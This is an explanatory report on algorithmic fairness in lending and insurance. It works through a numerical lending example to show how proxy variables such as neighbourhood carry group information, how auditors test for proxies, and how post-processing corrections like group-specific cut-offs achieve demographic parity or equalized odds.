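# Adjusting predictions or changing the model: what each fairness correction can do about proxy variables

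## Proxies, group disparities and the two places to correct them

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how statistical models treat different groups of people and what developers can do when that treatment is unjust. Most of the work concerns models that make predictions about individuals, such as whether a loan applicant will repay or how much a driver will claim from an insurer. The model gives each person a numerical score (R), and the lender or insurer bases a decision on it, often by accepting everyone whose score meets a cut-off. Characteristics on which the decision should not depend, such as race and sex, are called protected attributes (A).

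The simplest safeguard is to leave the protected attribute out of the data. American lenders exclude race and gender from their underwriting models to comply with fair-lending law, as Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) describe in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*. Researchers call this policy fairness through unawareness, and few of them think it is enough, because other variables carry information about the protected attribute and a model can use these proxies in its place. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as proxies in lending data.

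Deleting the proxies as well can remove information relevant to the decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that trains a system on twenty years of loan data with no record of skin colour. It repeats Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst's warning that the variables that reveal group membership are often legitimately relevant to the decision. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) looked for a way to remove the proxy effect from zip codes and credit scores while keeping those variables in the model.

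Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, examined premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. All 34 charge more in minority zip codes than in white zip codes of comparable risk, by between $34 and $158 a year. The data describe zip codes rather than individual drivers, so Huang and Hooker offer the result as an illustration, not a verdict on any one company. A price gap alone also does not show whether a proxy produced it. Establishing that requires knowing how a model comes to use an attribute that is not among its inputs.

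### How a group-blind model uses the group

Some proxies work alone and others only in combination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the name on a CV as an example of the first kind, and a person's browsing history, which contains many features that together reveal sex, as an example of the second. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that many small differences between groups can add up. When the chapter was written, a visit to pinterest.com was only slightly more common among American women than among men, which is far too small a difference to identify anyone's sex on its own. If independent, normally distributed features each differ in average by a tenth of a standard deviation between two equally large groups, the best guess of a person's group is right 52% of the time from one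 feature, 69% from 100 features, and 94% from 1,000.

The way this information gets into the score is easiest to see in an identity. Write Y for the outcome (1 if the applicant repays, 0 if not) and X for everything the model sees. A group-blind model, fitted without the protected attribute, aims at E[Y | X], the share of people with features X who repay. A group-aware model, which has the attribute as an input, aims at E[Y | X, A]. The law of total expectation connects them, as Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, set out for insurance premiums:

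E[Y | X] = Σₐ E[Y | X, A = a] · P(A = a | X)

The group-blind score is a weighted average of the scores that a group-aware model would give this person as a member of each group. Each weight is the probability that someone with these features belongs to that group. The weights amount to a guess about race or sex, but nobody has to build that guess in, because any fitting procedure that gets close to the best prediction from X also gets close to this weighted average.

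A variable can therefore act as a proxy only if it shifts the weights P(A = a | X) and the group-aware scores differ between groups. If the features carry no information about the group, the weights are the same for everyone and the score cannot track membership. If the group makes no difference to the outcome once X is known, the score is an average of identical numbers, so the weights have no effect. Lindholm and colleagues construct an insurance portfolio of the second kind. One rating variable has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected attribute and another 0.9, but the expected claim depends only on the first. The group-blind and group-aware prices are then the same, and neither involves any inference about the group.

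At the other extreme the features settle the group completely. One weight is 1, the rest are 0, and the group-blind score equals the group-aware score. Deleting the attribute has then changed nothing at all; *Classification* describes the result as an essentially equivalent classifier that reads the group from a "redundant encoding" in the remaining data. Most real models sit somewhere between these extremes. The part of a model's output that a proxy moves because of its link with the protected attribute is called proxy dependence. (Which variables deserve to be called proxies is a matter of dispute, and a strong correlation with the group is evidently not enough for proxy dependence.)

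### Measures of group disparity

A separate line of work ignores the route by which a score came about and compares results between groups. Write Ŷ = 1 for a favourable decision, here an approved loan. Four measures recur in this literature:

- **Demographic parity**, equal rates of favourable decisions: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).
- **Equal opportunity**, equal true positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1).
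- **Equalized odds**, equal true and false positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) for both y = 1 and y = 0.
- **Calibration within groups**, scores that mean what they say in each group: P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r for every score r and group a.

In lending, the true positive rate is the approval rate among applicants who would repay, and the false positive rate is the approval rate among those who would default. Some lenders predict default instead of repayment, which swaps the labels, so it helps to check which outcome a paper counts as positive.

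Hardt, Price and Srebro, who were dissatisfied with demographic parity, introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). A bank can meet demographic parity by choosing good risks in one group and choosing carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. If repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor, one that approves exactly the people who go on to repay, whereas equalized odds always allows it.

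Calibration lets the lender read a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance of a positive outcome, whichever group the applicant belongs to. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) use the fact that, when scores are calibrated within groups, the scores of a group's members add up to the number of members with a positive outcome. They show that, when the groups' base rates differ, a calibrated score cannot equalize both the average score of repayers and the average score of defaulters across groups unless it predicts perfectly.

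None of the four formulas contains X. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious, since they depend only on the group, the outcome and the score or decision. A group disparity and proxy dependence can therefore each occur without the other. The insurance price of Lindholm and colleagues involves no proxy inference, yet it violates both demographic parity and equalized odds because the variable that drives claims is distributed slightly differently across the protected attribute. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes the opposite case, in which a model favours a group through one feature and penalizes it through another, and the effects cancel in the approval rates. Judging a correction requires checking both the disparity and the proxy dependence, which is possible in a small example where every quantity is known.

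### A lending example

A bank has 200 loan applicants, 100 from group A = 0 and 100 from group A = 1. It knows two facts about each. The first is whether the applicant has a good payment record (L = 1), which is true of 40 people in group 0 and 60 in group 1. The second is whether the applicant lives in a favoured neighbourhood (N = 1), which is true of 20 people in group 0 and 80 in group 1. Within each group, record and neighbourhood are independent. The true chance of repaying is

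P(Y = 1 | L, N, A) = 0.3 + 0.1·L + 0.4·A

so N drops out. Once group and record are known, neighbourhood adds nothing.

The large term for the group stands for whatever affects repayment, differs between the groups and is missing from the bank's files. Coots and colleagues suggest one real candidate, unequal access to informal financial support when money is short. The example assumes the recorded outcomes are correct, so it does not cover label bias, meaning errors in the records that vary with the group or a proxy.

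The bank fits a group-blind model with plenty of data, so that it recovers E[Y | L, N] exactly. By the identity, the score is

R = 0.3 + 0.1·L + 0.4·P(A = 1 | L, N)

and only the last probability remains to be found. Bayes' rule gives it, most simply in the odds form that Sharma uses to measure how far a feature reveals the group. The groups are equally large, so the odds start at 1 to 1. A favoured neighbourhood is four times as common in group 1 (80% against 20%) and multiplies the odds by 4; an address elsewhere divides them by 4. A good record multiplies them by 60/40 = 1.5, and a poor one divides them by 1.5. An applicant with a good record and a favoured address thus has odds of 6 to 1 of belonging to group 1, a probability of 6/7 or 0.857, and a score of 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.857 = 0.743. The other three scores come out the same way.

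| Record | Neighbourhood | People in group 0 | People in group 1 | Probability of group 1 | Group-blind score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (L = 1) | Favoured (N = 1) | 8 | 48 | 0.857 | 0.743 |
| Poor (L = 0) | Favoured (N = 1) | 12 | 32 | 0.727 | 0.591 |
| Good (L = 1) | Other (N = 0) | 32 | 12 | 0.273 | 0.509 |
| Poor (L = 0) | Other (N = 0) | 48 | 8 | 0.143 | 0.357 |

Between rows with the same record, moving from another neighbourhood to the favoured one raises the score by 0.234. The true effect of neighbourhood is zero, so all of that increase is proxy dependence. The record is also a proxy, but a weaker one. A good record raises the score by 0.152, of which 0.1 is its real contribution and 0.052 comes from its link with the group. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, in which the variables left in a regression absorb part of the effect of the one left out.

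Suppose the bank approves everyone with a score above 0.55, which is also the average repayment rate over all 200 applicants. Only the two rows with favoured addresses clear the cut-off, so the bank approves 20 people from group 0 and 80 from group 1. The payment record has no influence on the decision, even though it is the only fact on file that helps predict repayment once the group is known.

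That gives a gap of 60 percentage points in approval rates, which violates demographic parity. The true positive rates are also 20% and 80%, and so are the false positive rates, because neighbourhood is unrelated to repayment within each group. Selecting by address therefore approves the same share of future repayers as of future defaulters in a group, which is no better than selecting at random within it.

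The score also gets the within-group ranking, the order of applicants in the same group, wrong. In both groups, an applicant with a poor record and a favoured address (0.591) ranks above one with a good record and an address elsewhere (0.509), although the applicant with the good record is 10 percentage points more likely to repay.

The score is miscalibrated within each group. On average it overestimates repayment in group 0, even though the cut-off rejects most of that group, and underestimates it in group 1. Among people with a score of 0.743, 40% of those in group 0 repay and 80% of those in group 1 do, so the score is correct only for the two groups combined. Across all of group 0, the scores add up to about 46.5 expected repayments, but the true figure is 34. For group 1, they add up to 63.5, and the true figure is 76. A group-aware model with the same cut-off would approve everyone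 in group 1 and nobody in group 0.

Coots and colleagues found a similar problem in 79,251 personal loans that an American online lending platform made in 2019. The platform withheld its own risk score, so they fitted a group-blind model to the same inputs. Their model underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. Loans to Black borrowers earned the lender 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Adding estimates of race and gender, inferred from names, aligned predicted and actual default rates for every group. Overall accuracy barely changed, as the probability of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer rose from 0.665 to 0.667. A developer who checked only that figure would have missed the problem. The correction would also have cut approvals of Black applicants by about 3 percentage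 points, which shows that repairing one disparity can widen another.

### Where a correction can act

The bank in the example can intervene at two points. One is post-processing, which keeps the model and changes how the bank uses its scores. In the standard form, defined by Hardt and colleagues, the new decision may depend only on the score, the applicant's group and perhaps a random draw. In this report, post-processing means this form unless a variant is named. The most common version sets group cut-offs, a separate acceptance threshold for each group. Post-processing doesn't require access to the training data or the model's inner workings, which is useful if the bank bought the model from someone else.

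The bank can instead train a different model by changing the training procedure, the inputs or the model's internal representation of applicants, which is called in-model debiasing. The literature usually divides this into pre-processing, which changes the data, and in-processing, which changes the fitting, but both change the scores themselves.

Reweighing training examples is a way of changing the model, though its name can suggest adjusting predictions. Kamiran and Calders list it among their techniques for preparing data. AIF360's *Reweighing*, part of the open-source fairness toolkit's documentation, describes it as giving each combination of group and label a different weight before classification. For instance, applicants from group 0 who repaid are rarer than they would be if group and repayment were unrelated, so each of them counts for more than one person when the model is fitted.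 The weights are used only during training, so the method adjusts nothing at decision time, and the model does not need anyone's group as an input.

For the 200 applicants, post-processing takes the four scores 0.743, 0.591, 0.509 and 0.357 and sets the outcome for each score separately in each group, whereas in-model debiasing replaces the scores.

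## Finding out whether a disparity runs through a proxy

The lending example gave the true effects, so proxy dependence was easy to calculate. An auditor of a real lender doesn't know those effects, so researchers and regulators have designed several tests that don't require them. The tests can give different results for the same model, partly because their designers mean different things by "proxy".

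### What counts as a proxy

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, sorted earlier definitions by whether they depend on correlation, causal effect or intention. Definitions based on correlation are the loosest. They make zip code a proxy for race in lending whenever it helps to predict race, whatever the lender does with it. Tschantz objects that this is too broad. The gene variant that causes sickle cell anaemia is more common in some racial groups than in others, so a test for it correlates with race, but a model that predicts the disease from the test is hardly using it as a stand-in for race. The correlation also depends on the population. A feature could correlate with race across the United States and in Atlanta but not in Georgia as a whole, so the auditor would have to choose which population to use.

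Causal definitions require more. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues count a feature as a proxy only if it lies downstream of the protected attribute, as an address does if race affects where people can live. In Tschantz's counterexample, an employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs prefers applicants willing to gather shopping carts. That willingness is a proxy for low costs, but neither causes the other, because good health causes both. Other causal definitions require that the feature change the model's prediction. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz add that the feature must be useful because of its link with the protected attribute. Proxy dependence comes closest to their definition, since it counts only the influence that comes from that link.

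Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, tests rival definitions of a proxy on cases and finds that each gets some wrong. Suppose a life insurer may not use genetic information, but its model uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership is a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's definition because it predicts claims only by predicting the genes. On Hellman's reading, zip code is not a proxy for race under the same definition, because it also predicts repayment through wealth and income and would still do so after adjusting for race. A historical definition, under which a feature is a proxy if past discrimination explains its correlation with the protected group, includes zip code but probably not membership of the Facebook group.

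A definition based on intention misses both. The US Supreme Court applied a test of intention in 1979 to Massachusetts's preference for veterans in state jobs. Nearly 98% of veterans were men, but the court would not treat the preference as sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted it because of its effect on women. By that standard, machine-learning models would almost never contain proxies, since developers rarely design them to look for any.

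Hellman concludes that how people use the term cannot settle which definition is right. People want to know when to treat a decision based on the feature as if it were based on the protected attribute, and that depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits and not others. Whichever definition is right, there is a numerical answer to how far neighbourhood moves a score because of its link with the group.

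### How well a feature reveals the group

The most direct approach is to measure how much a feature gives away about group membership. Auditors often use an average measure for this, such as a correlation. Sharma proposes a local test instead, which divides the values of a feature into regions (tenths of the population, for instance) and finds the region where members of the group make up the largest share. The feature counts as a proxy if that share reaches a threshold

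T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of the whole population and B is the strength of evidence the auditor requires. B is a Bayes factor: it states how many times more common the values in a region must be among members than among non-members. By Bayes' rule the odds of membership in such a region are B · π/(1 − π), and T is the same quantity written as a share. With B = 19 and a group that makes up 20% of the population, the odds are 19 × 0.25 = 4.75, so T = 4.75/5.75 = 0.826.

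A threshold of 0.95 corresponds to B = 19 for a group that makes up half the population. For a group that makes up 3%, the same strength of evidence gives a threshold of only 0.37, and a threshold of 0.95 corresponds to a B of about 614. If the threshold were 0.95 for every group, hardly any feature would count as a proxy for a small minority.

Sharma compared the local test with average measures on artificial data in which the group made up 20% of the population. The three features below had the same built-in strength of association with the group but different shapes.

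| Shape of the link | Largest share in any region | Absolute correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership rises steadily with the feature | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.263 |
| Members concentrated in one pocket of values | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.126 |
| Members concentrated at one rare value (1% of people) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.012 |

All three exceed 0.826. An auditor who relied on correlation would pass the feature with the pocket, even though a flexible model can easily identify the people in that pocket. Sharma found the same weakness in real census data, where being born in the United States had higher mutual information with Asian or Pacific Islander race than being born in China, India or Vietnam did. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which has patents pending on the method.

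The required strength of evidence, B, is a matter of judgement, and the result in the lending example depends on it. The share of group 1 in the favoured neighbourhood is 0.80. At B = 19, the threshold for a group that makes up half the population is 0.95, so neighbourhood passes even though it produces the whole 60-point gap in approvals. At B = 3, the level Sharma uses in a census illustration, the threshold is 0.75 and neighbourhood fails. Sharma suggests that lenders base B on features they already consider acceptable, such as credit scores, which makes the standard depend on existing practice.

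The local test also checks features one at a time, so it can miss combinations that reveal the group, as Sharma acknowledges. At B = 5 the threshold is 0.833. Neither a good record (0.60) nor a favoured address (0.80) reaches it alone, but applicants with both belong to group 1 with probability 0.857. Huang and Hooker describe a broader check, in which a classifier predicts the group from all the inputs together. They point out that successful prediction shows only that proxy discrimination is possible, not how much of it occurs in a particular pricing model.

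The local test has the same limit because it uses neither the outcome nor the model. The sickle cell test could strongly indicate race without contributing to proxy dependence. Sharma offers a way to adjust a flagged feature instead of deleting it, but a lender who acted on every flag would adjust some features that needed no correction.

### Whether a coefficient moves when the group enters the regression

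To find out whether a feature matters because of the group, an auditor can fit two regressions, one without the protected attribute and one with it:

P = μ + φW + γX + error

P = μ′ + φ′W + κA + γ′X + error

Here W is the suspected proxy and X the accepted factors. If W had been absorbing the effect of the group, its coefficient changes when A is added to the model, and the difference φ − φ′ measures how much. The US Federal Trade Commission used this logic in 2007 to examine credit-based insurance scores. Colorado's insurance regulator included it in a 2023 draft of testing rules for life insurance. Under that draft, a change in the coefficient of any non-traditional variable counts as evidence that the variable may contribute to unfair discrimination.

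By ordinary regression algebra, the shift equals κ times the coefficient on W in a regression of A on W and X. In the lending example, the outcome is repayment, W is neighbourhood and X is the payment record. The group's own effect, κ, is 0.4, and a favoured address raises the probability of belonging to group 1 by 0.584 among people with the same record. The product is 0.234, which is the whole coefficient on neighbourhood before the group is added. Adding the group therefore reduces that coefficient to zero, and the test recovers the proxy dependence exactly.

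The result changes if the auditor regresses the bank's score instead of repayment. The score is a fixed function of record and neighbourhood, linear in this example, so a regression on those two variables fits it perfectly. Adding group cannot improve the fit, so κ is zero and the coefficient on neighbourhood is 0.234 in both regressions. The auditor would find no shift, even though the model's use of neighbourhood is entirely proxy dependence.

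This matters because Colorado's draft and Huang and Hooker both use the approval decision or the premium as the regression's outcome. Huang and Hooker's Illinois regressions do show shifts, but they contain only three explanatory variables, which account for 44% of the variation in the average insurer's prices, so the indicator for a minority zip code can pick up parts of the pricing formula that the auditor left out. The shift shows that the tested variable, a state measure of average claims costs, was standing in for minority status in the auditor's regression, but not whether it does so in the insurer's formula.

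Huang and Hooker focus on the standard error. Auditors usually treat the two estimates of the coefficient as independent and add their variances. But both regressions use the same prices, so the estimates rise and fall together, and the variance of their difference is much smaller than the sum. For the insurer Farmers Automobile, the coefficient on claims costs shifts by 22.2%. This shift is 1.07 standard errors from zero under the usual formula, well within the range of chance, and 12.59 under the corrected formula. Across all 34 insurers, the correction shrinks the standard error by 92% on average. None of the shifts is statistically significant under the usual formula, but all 34 are with the correction, and 16 also exceed the 10% minimum that Huang and Hooker chose as large enough to matter.

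Tschantz raises a different difficulty. If two variables always agree, and so predict the outcome equally well, ridge regression (a method that penalizes large coefficients) gives each a coefficient of 0.5 when both are present and 1 when either is alone. Each variable then looks like a proxy for the other, whichever one the auditor treats as the protected attribute. The comparison also relies on the recorded outcomes being accurate. If a lender's records exaggerate defaults in one neighbourhood, neighbourhood keeps a coefficient after the auditor adds group membership to the model, and the auditor will mistake label bias for genuine relevance.

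### Association and influence together

Computer scientists have also looked for proxies inside the model. Anupam Datta, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a model uses a proxy when one of its components is associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output. A component can be a single input or a quantity that the model computes from several inputs. Samuel Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson extended the search to linear regression in 2018. In the lending example, such a search would include the combination of record and address that the local test missed at B = 5.

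Tschantz sets out the two conditions, association and influence. In the strict version of association, the component and the group must each predict the other perfectly. At a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, a person's locker room meets this standard for sex. Their locker number does not, because a person's sex does not reveal which locker they have, although a model could compute the locker room from the number. Datta and colleagues relax this standard to allow degrees of association. To test influence, the auditor changes the component, holds the other inputs fixed and checks whether the output changes.

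This shows whether the model uses the feature at all, which the local test leaves open, but it doesn't show why. Tschantz points out that the locker room would count as a proxy for sex even in a model that predicts which exit a gym user will want, where the room's location is plainly relevant. The measure of influence likewise covers a feature's whole effect. A good payment record raises the bank's score by 0.152, and only 0.052 of that is proxy dependence.

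Suppose that, in the lending example, the group had no effect of its own, and that a favoured address itself raised the chance of repaying by 0.234 and a good record raised it by 0.152. The bank would fit the same model, and neighbourhood would have the same correlation of 0.6 with the group and move the score by the same amount. Both measures would therefore have the same values as before, even though there would be no proxy dependence on neighbourhood.

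### When race itself is an estimate

All of these tests need to know who belongs to which group, and American lenders and insurers often do not. Auditors commonly estimate race from names and addresses. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts from the racial make-up of people with a given surname s and updates it with the place of residence g:

P(race | s, g) ∝ P(race | s) · P(g | race)

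A later version, BIFSG, adds the first name, and Colorado's draft recommends it where insurers lack recorded race. Both methods assume that, within a racial group, people's names are unrelated to where they live. This assumption fails wherever relatives live near each other.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, used BIFSG to label 1.85 million North Carolina voters with their most probable race, then compared the labels with the race the voters had reported. Of the voters labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black. But the method correctly labelled only 65% of the voters who had reported being Black, and it labelled 32% of those voters White.

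Such errors turn each regression coefficient into a blend. If n(k→j) is the number of people from group k who receive the label j, the coefficient for label j is on average

Σₖ n(k→j) · βₖ / Σₖ n(k→j)

where βₖ is the true effect for group k. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average monthly car insurance premiums for their zip code, age and sex. With reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 higher than White voters. The blending alone would cut this to $1.71, since the "Black" label includes many White voters and the "White" label many Black ones.

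The regression on estimated race gave a gap of $3.42. The errors were not random, because BIFSG tends to assign people to the majority group of their zip code. The labels therefore partly sort voters by neighbourhood, and premiums vary by neighbourhood too. After controlling for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with estimated race ($2.27) than with reported race ($1.74). An auditor who has only the estimates cannot tell in advance whether they overstate or understate the gap.

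In the local test, estimated labels tend to hide proxies. Sharma describes an estimator that assigns a probability of 0.9 to every member of a group and 0.1 to everyone else. A region where members truly make up 95% then appears to contain 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%, which falls below a threshold of 0.95. Lowering the threshold by the same calculation, here to 0.86, corrects this, but only if the estimator's errors are unrelated to the feature being tested. The correction therefore can't be used to test zip code when the race estimates come from addresses.

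Even purely random errors in the group labels distort the coefficient test. If 10% of the labels in the lending example were wrong at random, adding the label to the repayment regression would reduce the coefficient on neighbourhood from 0.234 to 0.111 instead of to zero. The auditor would wrongly attribute almost half of the original coefficient to neighbourhood itself.

### Two worlds with the same numbers

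Accurate labels and repayment records would let an auditor distinguish the two versions of the lending example. At a score of 0.743, 40% of group 0 and 80% of group 1 repay in the original, while 74% of each group repays in the altered version. Hardt and colleagues constructed a pair of cases that lack even this difference. They make the two groups equally large and write the group and the outcome as −1 or 1 instead of 0 or 1, so Y = 1 means repayment and Y = −1 means default.

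- **A surrogate for the group.** The feature X₁ reveals the group completely (X₁ = A) but has no bearing of its own on repayment. Hardt and colleagues suggest the language spoken at home or a great-great-grandfather's profession. The chance of repaying is 1/(1 + e^(−2a)) in group a, which is 88% in one group and 12% in the other. A second feature, X₂, such as financial activity, equals Y plus standard normal noise. The best score is R = X₁ + X₂.
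- **A directly relevant feature.** Wealth, X₃, follows a different distribution in each group. In group a it comes from a normal distribution with mean a + 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2a)), and otherwise from one with mean a − 1, both with variance 1. The chance of repaying depends on wealth alone and equals 1/(1 + e^(−2x)) at wealth x. The best score is R = X₃.

Within each group, the scores have the same distribution in both worlds. In the surrogate world, R is a + Y plus noise, so it is centred on a + 1 for people who repay and on a − 1 for people who default. These two cases occur in the same proportions as those used to generate X₃ in the wealth world.

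The chance of repaying at a given score is also the same in both worlds. In the surrogate world, the log-odds of repaying start at 2a for a member of group a. Observing X₂ = x adds 2x, because of the shape of the normal distribution, so the total is 2(a + x), which is twice the score. In the wealth world, the log-odds are twice the score by definition. The distribution of scores in each group and the chance of repaying at each score together determine the joint distribution of outcome, group and score, so the two worlds can't be distinguished using those three variables alone.

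Suppose two applicants, one from each group, both have a score of 0.5. In either world, each has a 73% chance of repaying. In the wealth world, they are equally rich. In the surrogate world, the applicant from group 1 has a financial record of −0.5 and the applicant from group −1 has one of 1.5. They have the same score only because the model adds a point for group 1 and subtracts a point for group −1.

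Every measure in the previous section therefore has the same value in both worlds, including the approval gap at any cut-off and the gaps in true and false positive rates. In both, the score is calibrated within groups and violates equalized odds. A gap in rates can arise whether the score works through a surrogate for the group or uses only a relevant feature, so it cannot show proxy dependence on its own.

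More data of the same kind would not help. Hardt and colleagues show that an auditor could have all three features, with X₃ = X₁ + X₂, and still not know which world produced them. The local test would flag wealth as well as the surrogate, because among people with wealth of 1.5 or more, members of group 1 outnumber members of group −1 by about 75 to 1. To tell the worlds apart, the auditor needs to know something about the features themselves, for example that money helps people repay loans and an ancestor's profession does not.

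A correction that uses only the score and the group also lacks that information, so it reaches equalized odds the same way in both worlds, by subtracting A from the score. In the surrogate world, this removes the surrogate and leaves the applicant's financial record. In the wealth world, the score never used the group, but the correction still subtracts a point from the score of every member of the richer group and adds one to the score of every member of the poorer group.

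## How predictions are adjusted after fitting

Colleges that buy software to predict which students will drop out can often correct it only by post-processing, as McConvey, Zhai and colleagues explain in *Fairness Theatre* (2026). The vendor chooses the features and trains the model, and the contract generally bars the college from changing it. That leaves mainly the software's probabilities for the college to adjust.

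Hardt and colleagues call the new decision rule a derived predictor. It uses only the score and the group, so members of the same group with the same score have the same chance of approval.

### A cut-off for each group

To achieve demographic parity, the lender picks an approval rate and sets each group's score cut-off so that this share of the group lies above it. Suppose the bank in the lending example wants to keep making 100 loans, so it aims to approve half of each group. In group 0, the bank uses a cut-off of 0.5 and approves the 52 people who scored 0.509 or more. In group 1, it uses a cut-off of 0.7 and approves the 48 people who scored 0.743. The gap in approval rates falls from 60 percentage points to 4. The remaining gap comes from ties, since the model produces only four different scores. The bank can close it by choosing at random among tied applicants, approving 30 of the 32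 people in group 0 who scored 0.509 and 2 of the 32 in group 1 who scored 0.591.

Reject-option methods can have the same effect as setting a separate cut-off for each group. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes them as changing decisions only for people whose scores fall in an interval around the boundary. If the bank approves everyone from group 0 and refuses everyone from group 1 with scores between 0.5 and 0.7, it has set a cut-off of 0.5 for group 0 and 0.7 for group 1.

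For equal opportunity, the lender follows the same steps among past applicants who repaid. It picks a true positive rate and finds the cut-off in each group that achieves it. When scores vary continuously, two fixed cut-offs are enough. The lowest expected loss achievable at each rate is a convex function of that rate, so the lender can find the best rate by repeatedly narrowing the interval it searches.

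In the example, a cut-off of 0.7 in group 1 approves 50.5% of its future repayers. To match that, the bank must approve everyone in group 0 with a favoured address and 81% of those with a score of 0.509. The false positive rates are still unequal, at 43.6% in group 0 and 40% in group 1.

### Equalized odds and the lottery between cut-offs

Equalized odds requires both rates to match, and a cut-off sets both at once. The simplest case is a model that gives only a yes or a no. The lender then has four numbers to choose. Write p₁ₐ for the probability of approving a member of group a whom the model accepted, and p₀ₐ for the probability of approving one whom it refused. The new rates are

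TPRₐ(new) = p₁ₐ · TPRₐ + p₀ₐ · (1 − TPRₐ)

FPRₐ(new) = p₁ₐ · FPRₐ + p₀ₐ · (1 − FPRₐ)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Both are linear in the four probabilities, and so is the expected cost of wrong decisions. Hardt and colleagues therefore minimize the cost with a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, under the condition that the new rates agree across groups.

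On a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, the rates that adjustment can achieve for each group form a four-sided region. Its corners correspond to refusing everyone, approving everyone, following the model, and doing the opposite of what the model recommends. The solution must lie where the groups' regions overlap.

This helps the bank very little if it has kept only its decisions at the 0.55 cut-off. Both rates were 20% in group 0 and 80% in group 1, so both regions collapse onto the diagonal, where future repayers and defaulters are equally likely to be approved. The bank could keep all 20 approvals in group 0 and approve 37.5% of the people it had refused there, while keeping 62.5% of its 80 approvals in group 1. Every rate would then be 50%, which satisfies equalized odds, but approving applicants by coin toss would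 produce the same rates.

Scores contain more information than yes-or-no predictions. Lowering a group's cut-off from the top of the scale to the bottom traces out its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the true positive rate and false positive rate at each cut-off.

| Lowest score accepted | Group 0: false positive rate | Group 0: true positive rate | Group 1: false positive rate | Group 1: true positive rate |
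|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.743 | 7.3% | 9.4% | 40.0% | 50.5% |
| 0.591 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.509 | 49.1% | 57.6% | 90.0% | 92.6% |
| 0.357 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No pair of fixed cut-offs gives both groups the same two rates, unless the bank approves everyone or no one. A lottery fills in the gaps. If the bank applies one cut-off to a random share of a group and another cut-off to the rest, the group's rates land on the straight line between the two points. With lotteries, a group can reach its whole convex hull, meaning the area between the diagonal and its ROC curve after straight lines have bridged any dents. It cannot get above the hull with cut-offs, so a pair of rates that both groups share must lie in the region common to both hulls. (The definition of a derived predictor would also let the bank accept a score of 0.509 and refuse one of 0.591, but the standard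 algorithm only moves cut-offs.)

The best choices lie on the upper edge of the common region. At each false positive rate, that edge is as high as the lower of the two hulls, so the group for which the score predicts worst sets the limit for both groups.

A bank that lends to applicants with scores above 0.55 behaves as if a bad loan cost 0.55/0.45 = 1.22 times as much as a missed good one. With that cost ratio, the point in the common region with the lowest total cost has a false positive rate of 49.1% and a true positive rate of 57.6%. Group 0 reaches it with a fixed cut-off of 0.5. Group 1 could have a true positive rate of 58.2% at the same false positive rate, so the lottery has to make decisions for group 1 slightly worse to match group 0. The bank approves everyone in group 1 with a score of 0.743, 21% of those with 0.591 and 8% of those with 0.509. This mixes three cut-offs because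 the score has only four values. With a continuous score, two cut-offs are enough. The bank then approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves those in between with a fixed probability.

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to measure how much profit a lender would keep under each requirement, if the lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default. A single cut-off for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

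Much of the cost of equalized odds comes from requiring exact equality. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, let the lender choose a permitted gap r. Their linear program chooses a point inside each group's hull to minimize the total cost, provided that no two groups differ by more than r in either rate. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of 0.05 moves every group onto the edge of its hull, and no lottery is needed. The cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7 in the lending example leave gaps of 7 and 9 percentage points, so they already satisfy r = 0.1, though not at the lowest cost. Cruz and Hardt released their method as a software package, error-parity.

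Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, extend the approach to several fairness requirements at once. They pick target rates for each group inside that group's hull, then mix cut-offs to reach the targets while changing as few of the model's decisions as possible. On data about reoffending and income, this method kept demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity (in lending, equal repayment rates among approved applicants) all within chosen tolerances at the same time.

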